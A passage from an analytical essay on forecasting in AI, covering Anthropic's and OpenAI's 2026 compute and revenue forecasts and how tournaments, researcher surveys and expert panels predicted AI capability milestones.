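Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on the short-term compute and on $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

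Anthropic hasn't disclosed how much extra it paid for short-term compute. If short-term compute costs 50 percent more than compute ordered earlier, about $1.7 billion of the $5.0 billion was extra cost. If it costs twice as much, the extra cost was $2.5 billion. Either amount would be a large expense, 10 to 15 percent of the quarter's revenue, but far too small to threaten the company. These estimates exclude sales that Anthropic lost because it couldn't get compute at any price.

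The supplier was probably SpaceX. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic made a series of deals to buy up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029. SpaceX earned $5.028 billion in the third quarter from an unnamed customer that Bloomberg reported was Anthropic. Either side can end the deals on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

Paying more for a contract like that can be sensible. Suppose a unit of compute costs $100 a year on a long contract and $150 a year on one with 90 days' notice. If the company turns out not to need the unit, it still pays $100 on the long contract, but only about $37 on the short one. Over the first year, the short contract is cheaper on average if the chance of needing the unit is below about 56 percent. So a company should use long contracts for demand it is fairly sure of and short ones for demand that may not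 appear. The extra cost is partly the result of a bad forecast and partly an insurance premium. But SpaceX can give notice too, perhaps before the replacement data centers are ready, so the insurance isn't complete.

### OpenAI's $70 billion and $50 billion

In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $70 billion, based on what the company had told investors. In October, OpenAI gave investors a figure of almost $50 billion for the same month. The figures differed because OpenAI had counted its sales in two ways.

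Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains the difference using the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider such as Amazon. Anthropic counts the whole $100 as revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense (gross counting). For some partner sales, OpenAI counts only its own share (net counting). If the provider keeps $16, gross revenue is $100 and net revenue is $84, but the AI company has $84 to spend in both cases. Accounting rules allow both methods, depending on who controls the sale. OpenAI had produced the $70 billion figure because investors wanted a number they could compare with Anthropic's.

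The choice between gross and net counting matters much less for Anthropic. Reuters found that cloud partners keep about 16 percent of the Anthropic sales they handle, and that these sales made up half of its revenue last year. Net counting would therefore lower Anthropic's revenue by about 8 percent, whereas gross counting raised OpenAI's by 40 percent. A 16 percent cut can't explain OpenAI's increase, because its partners would have to sell $125 billion a year to keep $20 billion. Either they keep a much larger share of each sale, or OpenAI added sales that it normally leaves out entirely.

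As a result, the two companies were about level in September on gross counting, at around $70 billion each, but Anthropic was ahead on net counting, with roughly $62 billion to OpenAI's $50 billion. These figures are rough because they use Anthropic's average for the quarter and last year's share of partner sales. The net figure is the better guide to how much compute a company can afford, and relying on the $70 billion would have meant overestimating OpenAI's means by 40 percent.

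Even the lower number is partly a forecast. Landymore reports that OpenAI combines its income from active subscriptions with a projection, based on recent use, of how much customers will use its other products over the year. If use falls, the company will not receive all the revenue it has annualized.

### Two months without growth

At the end of November, OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion, 20 percent less than the company had hoped, according to a source who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI must therefore have hoped for about $62 billion. Its revenue had grown by 50 percent between the second and third quarters, and two more months at that pace would have brought it to about $65 billion, slightly more than the company had hoped for.

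OpenAI may have set a high target on purpose, but the miss shows how quickly demand can change. Insiders blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2 and customers who hadn't increased their spending. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also links the reported stagnation to that model. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing rapidly and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity.

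OpenAI has less room for such a miss than Anthropic because it plans to lose money for years. In 2025 it had $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors). When it announced its research intern target that October, it was planning about $1.4 trillion of compute. Its more recent internal projections show that between 2026 and 2030 it will spend about $278 billion more than it takes in, according to *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026), which cites the Financial Times.

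That plan depends on two forecasts, one of what customers will spend and one of what investors will provide. They are likely to fail together, because investors base their decisions on revenue growth. This may already be happening. OpenAI reportedly cut the target for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and was still struggling to complete it. Its operating loss last quarter was $13.5 billion, so $20 billion would cover less than five months of losses at that rate. (The money would last somewhat longer if part of the loss is non-cash costs such as employee shares.)

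### Opposite errors

Anthropic's forecasts were too low and OpenAI's latest one was too high, but this does not establish that Anthropic's caution was right. Anthropic was cautious in February, and demand then grew much faster than it had told investors to expect, so it paid extra for compute. With hindsight, it should have ordered more. Ordering less was still reasonable at the time, because nobody could rule out slower growth and the company was much smaller.

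OpenAI's losses show that it needs outside money to survive a bad forecast, while Anthropic can cover one from its own reserves for a while. The losses don't measure how much compute OpenAI ordered in error, because it may be using all its machines to train models that will earn back their cost later.

The two companies' positions also reversed within months. In the third quarter, OpenAI had an impressive model and Anthropic's growth slowed. In the fourth, OpenAI's new model disappointed customers. Total demand for AI may be easier to predict than one company's share of it, but each company signs its own contracts for computing power, and these last for years.

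A company with too much compute can rent it to one with too little. Musk's SpaceX, for example, is renting chips to Anthropic, a competitor of his xAI. Renting reduces the cost of idle compute and so justifies larger orders, as long as another company needs more. If demand falls across the industry, nobody will want to rent the spare machines, so Co will be highest when every company has ordered too much.

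Anthropic is making much larger bets than Amodei was willing to make in February. Its committed payments average about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, including any conditional contracts that go ahead. In the third quarter, it spent 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue. At that ratio, it would need about $200 billion of revenue a year to support these payments, which is three times its current rate and close to its own projection for 2028. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei told CNBC that it was difficult to predict how much compute the company needed, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says predicting compute demand is difficult* (2026). Anthropic's last projection for 2028 was far too low, and this one could be too. But if it is too high by an error of the same size, Anthropic would have about $70 billion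 of revenue and $116 billion of payments.

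## Forecasts made years ahead: the 2022 tournament and the surveys of AI researchers

Anthropic's compute contracts run past 2030, so whether they pay off depends partly on what AI can do several years from now. Companies publish almost no scorable forecasts that far ahead. Outsiders have collected some through a 2022 tournament and surveys of AI researchers that began in 2016. Most of the forecasts about AI that can now be checked underestimated how quickly it would progress.

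### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to improve forecasting, brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the others were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Until the end of October, they answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about whether humanity would survive the century.

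An ordinary tournament pays people for accuracy when the questions resolve, which would be impossible after human extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had also pointed out that such payments work badly for questions about extinction because the feedback comes far too slowly. FRI therefore rewarded participants both for accurate predictions and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation built around these two rewards.

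By the middle of 2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what AI went on to achieve:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
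| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for high school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, so their Brier score for the question is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955. The experts had given it an 8.6 percent chance, so theirs is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored better, at 0.25.

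The experts gave the result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, although the two scores look similar. If no AI had won gold, the experts would have scored 0.0074 and the superforecasters 0.0005, a difference of only 0.007. Because AI succeeded, the experts' higher probability made their score 0.12 better than the superforecasters'.

### How the groups tied

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from luck.

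Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Superforecasters and experts both gave these low probabilities and got nearly the same good scores, which diluted the difference on AI. On climate technology, the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

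FRI's comparison uses experts' answers in their own fields. The AI experts predicted faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did, and the climate experts predicted faster progress in green technology. So the experts' advantage on AI might come from knowing the subject or from a tendency to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right this time. Four questions are too few to tell which, especially since better language models would raise the results on all four.

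The tie is therefore a poor reason to trust both groups equally about AI. The evidence modestly favors the experts, though they also greatly underestimated what AI would achieve. Forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, so it gives little support to either side of the argument about those risks. The tournament's median probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on surveys of researchers.

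The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But a simple rule that extended the current trend also beat the individuals, and the median was no more accurate than the rule. FRI cautions that the rule benefited from the many questions about slow-moving quantities and rare events. A company planning a data center could reasonably start from the trend line, then ask any forecaster who departs from it to give a specific reason.

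The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 percent and experts at 9 percent, almost the same split as on the olympiad question.

### Asking thousands of researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, led a survey of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The respondents had recently published at leading AI conferences or, since 2023, in a leading journal. Scott Alexander's 2023 essay *Through a Glass Darkly* gives the size of the 2016 survey and the first two response rates. The other figures come from Grace and her co-authors.

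| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

With response rates this low, the respondents could be unrepresentative. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods argues that the bias is small. In 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, every author it could reach from six publication venues. It paid respondents and kept the invitation vague, so that people with strong views about risk would have no special reason to reply. It also looked up details of those who hadn't replied. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than average to answer, and they expected human-level machines sooner, so if everyone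 had replied, the forecast dates would probably have been somewhat earlier.

The questions are about when a milestone will be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could reach it in less than a year if it chose to. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10 percent chance within 5 years, 50 percent within 15 and 90 percent within 40. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged all the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent. The result isn't quite the same as the median respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgment calls.

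AI researchers' forecast date for machines that can do every task barely changed between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT came out. The 2023 survey drew on more venues than the 2022 one, but researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions, so the change in the sample doesn't explain the shift.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

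In 2023 the researchers' forecast date for automating every occupation was 69 years later than their date for automating every task. This makes little sense, because an occupation is a collection of tasks. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation, or be very close to it.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. That may have made full automation seem more remote. The gap exceeded 60 years in both earlier surveys, so it isn't an accident of one sample.

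The dates also depend on how the question is worded. Half of the respondents named a year for a given probability ("When will there be a 50 percent chance?"), and the other half named a probability for a given number of years ("What is the chance within 20 years?"). In 2023, the first group's answers put a 50 percent chance of AI being able to do every task 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines these two estimates, about 2040 and about 2057.

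Alexander's explanation is that most respondents had never considered these questions in such terms and made up an answer on the spot. Many of them had spent their careers on narrow problems such as image recognition. If he is right, having thousands of respondents doesn't help much, because a larger sample makes the average response to a particular wording more precise but doesn't make the answers better considered.

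### Why the 2016 milestones looked so good

The surveys also asked about more concrete milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high school history essay. When Alexander graded the 2016 answers in 2023, he found them about right. Six milestones had arrived before the date by which the researchers gave them a 50 percent chance, and six had arrived later or were overdue. The only result outside the researchers' 90 percent range was for the video game Angry Birds, where AI still hadn't beaten the best human players. The researchers had predicted the history essay for 2023, and Alexander also dated its arrival to that year.

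The 2022 survey's forecasts for the same list were much less accurate. Nine milestones arrived before the researchers' dates, and the researchers had given eight of them less than a 10 percent chance of arriving so early. ChatGPT reached five of these within about three months of the survey, including answering factual questions whose answers anyone could look up. The researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years. Three more had already been reached before the survey. For example, an AI had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but respondents in 2022 predicted that this would happen in 2027.

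The score of nine early and none late makes the forecasts look worse than it should, though. Every date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so no milestone could be late yet in 2023. The five milestones that ChatGPT reached are better evidence, because they were reached almost immediately after the survey, and those forecasts were wrong regardless of when the other milestones are reached. But one product reached all five, so they count as fewer than five separate mistakes.

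The researchers surveyed in 2016 were either lucky or good at judging what was five or ten years away, but their apparent accuracy in 2023 did not extend to their longest forecasts. Alexander could grade only milestones that had arrived or whose dates had passed, which left out the most distant ones. The researchers had expected AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals in 2066. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem, so the forecast was about 40 years too late.

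Alexander suspects luck. He suggests that people pick a number of years that sounds right for a hard but possible problem, and give the same number whenever they are asked. Someone who always says "six years" would have named 2022 in 2016 and 2028 in 2022. If AI reached the milestone in 2023, the first forecast would be off by one year and the second by five. In the six years between the two surveys, the forecast date for the typical milestone moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had always given the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same date.

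Earlier forecasts show the same pattern. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, whose study of 95 predictions found experts no better than anyone else, also found that people tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the prediction. Sarma and colleagues call this moving horizon bias and note that the data behind it are limited. A forecaster who always says "20 years" isn't learning from progress, but one of those forecasts will eventually be right. Grace's respondents fit the pattern less well on human-level AI than on the smaller milestones. They were reacting to something, because their estimate for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

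### The Riemann hypothesis, 28 years early

The surveys' worst misses were in mathematics. Beginning in 2023, the milestones included solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, is one of the seven. In the December 2024 wave, the median date for AI solving a famous open problem of this kind was about 2054. (This number still needs checking against the full results, which the AI Impacts FAQ, written in 2025, describes as "coming soon".)

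On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium Prize Problem, the one on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

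The forecast of 2054 was therefore 28 years too late, at a lead time of less than two years. The error is slightly larger under the survey's definition, in which a milestone is feasible once a lab could reach it within a year. If OpenAI could publish a solution in September 2026, the milestone was feasible by about September 2025.

A median of 2054 doesn't show how much probability the researchers put on the next two years. If the chance of a solution is the same in every year that begins without one, that median implies about a 4 percent chance by September 2026. That gives a Brier score of 0.92, close to the superforecasters' score on the olympiad.

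Other forecasters expected a solution sooner, but their forecasts were still too late. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) put 60 percent on AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035, with about a one-in-four chance before 2030. The Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided Claude towards the proof, so the proof might not count. That condition could justify a forecast one or two years later, but hardly one nine years later.

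Even people who followed the subject closely in 2026 were surprised. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, had called OpenAI's 722 manuscripts arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics. Six weeks later, he still described Alpöge's announcement as a huge surprise. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier".

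### Did forecasters distrust the trend?

One explanation of these misses is that people don't trust trends enough. They see AI improving quickly, assume that it must soon slow down, and forecast something more moderate. The tournament offers some support for this, since extending the trend was more accurate than the individual forecasters. It would also explain the climate errors, where participants expected a breakthrough despite little sign of one in the recent pace. But FRI's result combines all the questions, so it doesn't prove that a trend line would have been right about AI.

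Even a forecaster who trusted the trend underestimated progress. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and gave figures for what AI could do at the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed those figures in October and found that progress had exceeded them. He did better than most, and he thinks superforecasters did worst. Distrust of trends may therefore explain part of the error, but AI progress also sped up.

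It isn't clear which trend forecasters should have extended to predict a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. AI had solved no Millennium Prize Problems in any year before 2026, so extending that trend would have predicted zero again. Forecasters would have needed a trend in something else, such as scores on hard mathematics tests, and a way to tell what score corresponds to a proof of the hypothesis, which nobody had. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, recalls that in the middle of 2025, 16 months before the proof, the big news was that AI had matched the world's best high school students.

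### Or did the questions only look hard?

The other explanation is that people who want a sign of dangerous or transformative AI choose problems that seem far beyond current machines. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that 20 years ago, even his most skeptical colleagues would have accepted AI solving Millennium Prize Problems as a sign that it was time to panic. Yudkowsky says that people named the Riemann hypothesis most often. They named it because they thought it was hard, so it is unsurprising that forecasters gave it a late date.

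Selection of this kind can make forecasts look biased even when the forecasters aren't. Suppose AI will be able to do each of 100 tasks in exactly ten years. Forecasters' estimates for these tasks correctly average ten years, with a standard deviation of five. If a survey includes only the 20 tasks with the longest estimates, those estimates will average 17 years, and AI will be able to do the tasks seven years earlier than forecast, on average.

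If this is what happened, forecasts about less glamorous matters should not show the same bias. This can be tested with forecasts of AI progress that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, commissioned on Metaculus in 2019, with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias across those 69. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

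This fits the idea that tests of ability look harder than they are, but the evidence isn't conclusive. Prieto doubts that some of the other questions had much to do with AI progress. Several concerned the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and a count of papers over six months depends on when conference deadlines fall.

The surveys of researchers provide better evidence that people misjudge what is hard for a machine. Alexander found a correlation of only about 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to reach milestones and the actual order. They expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone first, but it still had not done so in 2023. People seem to rate a task by how hard it is for a person, and proving the Riemann hypothesis is among the hardest tasks by that standard. But a computer can check a proof, which gives an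 AI a clear signal to train on. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI good at anything that someone can definitively test.

The choice of milestones doesn't fully explain the errors. Nobody chose "answer factual questions that anyone could look up" because it sounded distant, yet the researchers thought it was more than four years away when it was three months away. For milestones like that one, they had more likely failed to notice how quickly language models were improving. For the famous mathematical problems, how hard they looked probably mattered more. Even so, the choice of questions could produce an error of 28 years only if people's sense of what is hard for AI was wrong by decades.

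Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts made about two years ahead were less accurate than those made less than a year ahead. The Metaculus forecasts did only slightly better than chance at both lead times.

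## Forecasts made one year ahead: the 2025 AI Digest survey and the LEAP panel

Many of the Metaculus questions had little to do with AI's abilities, so they are weak evidence of how well people forecast those abilities a year ahead. Two later projects used more relevant questions. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers what AI would achieve in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the 2022 tournament, has surveyed a large panel regularly since June 2025. AI Digest's readers forecast benchmark scores well and revenue badly, while FRI's panel has underestimated both.

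### What AI Digest's readers expected

The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part and could skip any question. Most came from AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, so they don't represent any wider group. Epoch AI, which analyzed the results, found that 73 percent had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, while the researchers in the 2023 survey had put this at 2047. Such a group might be expected to overestimate how fast AI would improve.

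Five questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine learning problems, scored so that the code a model starts with gets 0 and an expert's solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems in Python software, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking contests, and OSWorld uses simple office tasks on a computer. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard math problems.

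| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact, but partly by luck, because it fell between two groups that were wrong in opposite directions. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and reported that it scored about 24 percent on the benchmark. The median forecast was about 30 percentage points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterward.

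The RE-Bench result is also uncertain, because it comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have scored higher.

The readers were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that companies train their models specifically for this benchmark. Others started from o3's reported 72 percent and expected the score to keep climbing quickly. But o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem, and the organizers counted only single-attempt scores, the highest of which was just 70 percent by May. Epoch AI still finds the overestimate slightly puzzling. Together, the models it had tested solved 87 percent of the problems, so a single model would have had to beat all of them combined to score 88 percent.

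The Cybench forecast had the largest error, at 20 points too low. Some respondents said only that the benchmark was hard, without extending the trend. Others expected companies not to publish high hacking scores, to avoid scrutiny. The organizers had also told respondents that the best score so far was 35 percent, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45 percent for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had added the 27-point gain they predicted to the correct figure, they would have forecast 72 percent and halved their error.

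### Risk levels

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated models' dangerous abilities in four areas as low, medium, high or critical. The ratings described what a model could do before OpenAI added safeguards.

| Area | Increase | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
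| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None: OpenAI dropped the category |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

The average Brier score on the three resolved questions is 0.26, slightly worse than answering "50 percent" every time. Most of the error comes from the weapons question. Many respondents doubted that a model could help an expert invent a new kind of threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also reach "high" by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have done so.

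Whether the weapons question should count is debatable, because OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave the question unresolved. Without it, the average score would be 0.14. All three forecasts concern grades that OpenAI gives itself, so respondents had to predict the company's decisions as well as its models' abilities.

### Revenue and public concern

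Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Some respondents may have forecast revenue for the whole calendar year, which would be lower than annualized revenue. This was probably uncommon, because of the 33 respondents who explained their answers, nine clearly meant annualized revenue and only two clearly meant the full year.

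An outdated starting point explains more of the error. The organizers gave the three companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, the combined figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure respondents were given. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which is still more than $8 billion too low. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. OpenAI had better information, and its own forecast was also too low, though by much less. It projected revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025 and took in $13.07 billion.

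The survey's respondents overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. Gallup, a polling company, regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and in 2024 fewer than 0.5 percent named computers or advancing technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2 percent, and the result was about 0.6 percent. A few respondents forecast more than 5 percent, some of them because they expected AI to take many jobs.

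Looking at the other answers in Gallup's poll would have helped the readers. In April 2025, 2 percent of Americans named crime and 1 percent named terrorism, so the readers were predicting that as many people would name technology as had named crime. Epoch AI suspects that most readers didn't think hard about the number and picked a round one.

These results go against a common view, which Dwarkesh Patel has expressed, that AI gets more impressive as fast as the optimists expect but more useful only as fast as the skeptics expect. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, reported in Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since customers may pay for tools that later disappoint them, but at least in 2025, even people who expected rapid progress underestimated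 revenue.

### Why early and late dates scored the same

The one-year forecasts do little to show whose long-term views to trust, because people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected them later. On the five benchmarks, the first group averaged −0.014 and the second +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 39 percent of the time.

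The early group did forecast higher benchmark scores, but people can also agree about next year's scores and disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organizers, whose median forecast for AGI was at one point around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. An important difference between them is how strongly each thinks a high benchmark score is evidence that a model can do a real job.

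The respondents' median date for human-level machines was 2030, and their benchmark forecasts were about right. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the AI Futures Project (a research group where Lifland also works), says this would "naively indicate" that AI is on track for 2030. But respondents with later dates were just as accurate, so the same argument would support their dates too.

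### Ranges that were too narrow

About a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. For the five benchmarks, between 70 and 87 percent of the ranges contained the result. The share was 73 percent for public concern and only 58 percent for revenue. The average across the seven questions is 77 percent, close to the intended 80 and far better than the 36 percent that finance chiefs achieved when forecasting the stock market.

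This is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems. Everyone forecast the same seven outcomes, so a single surprise, such as the jump in revenue, can fall outside many people's ranges at once. A year with two such surprises would have made the same people look badly overconfident. People who give ranges may also be more careful than those who don't.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher in AI security, ran a similar exercise for readers of his website. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), he argued that when a field moves this fast, people forget what they recently thought was impossible, and that writing forecasts down prevents this. He asked readers for ranges they were 90 percent sure contained the answer. These ranges were too narrow, since the answers fell outside them more than one time in ten.

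### The LEAP panel

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is larger and less self-selected. FRI chose 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Twenty of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia. FRI also surveys about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Not everyone answers each time, and LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had replies from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

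Each wave of questions covers a theme, such as science or robotics. Panelists forecast quantities and events that FRI can check later, and explain their reasoning. FRI plans to run the panel for three years and repeat some questions, so it can see who was right and who changed their mind.

The early LEAP waves showed little sign that economists doubt AI progress or that staff at AI companies exaggerate it, despite their reputations for doing so. FRI compared each pair of expert groups on many questions and found a statistically significant difference in 7.8 percent of the comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. Experts disagreed much more within each profession than between professions.

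Most of LEAP's questions are still open, but events have already overtaken several forecasts or nearly so:

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 14% | no figure | no figure | At least 33% shortly after the survey |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
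| Share of group expecting AI to saturate FrontierMath by end of 2030 | 23% | no figure | 6% | AI scored 94% by September 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | no figure | $90 billion | no figure | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | 2033 | About level by November 2026 |

LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from November and December 2025 in which the median expert expected the best model to reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

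Results overtook this five-year forecast almost at once, but the test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment. The best models had solved one each when FRI asked the question, and GPT-5.2 later solved five. The median expert was therefore predicting about two solved problems for 2026. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, gives a higher score of 53 percent for the end of 2025. The problems change over time, which may explain the difference.

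The time horizon forecasts were overtaken, or very nearly, even faster. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest 80 percent time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The experts forecast 3.4 hours by December, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The horizon had doubled in under three weeks because METR measured one much better model, and forecasters can't predict the month of such a jump from a trend line.

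ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. FRI's short summary of the survey called superforecasters the group most bullish about AI on this benchmark, because their median date for an AI win was the earliest. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to the word "bullish". (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the matter.) Many superforecasters had expected an early AI win because of how the benchmark works, and thought it wouldn't mean much. For example, many of the questions concern weather, sports or financial prices, where AI can draw on plenty of data. FRI's full report included these reservations, but its summary left most of them out.

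*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, so by November 2026 the doubts about the date, at least, were unwarranted. The superforecasters came closest, with a date about two years too late.

### A share is not a probability

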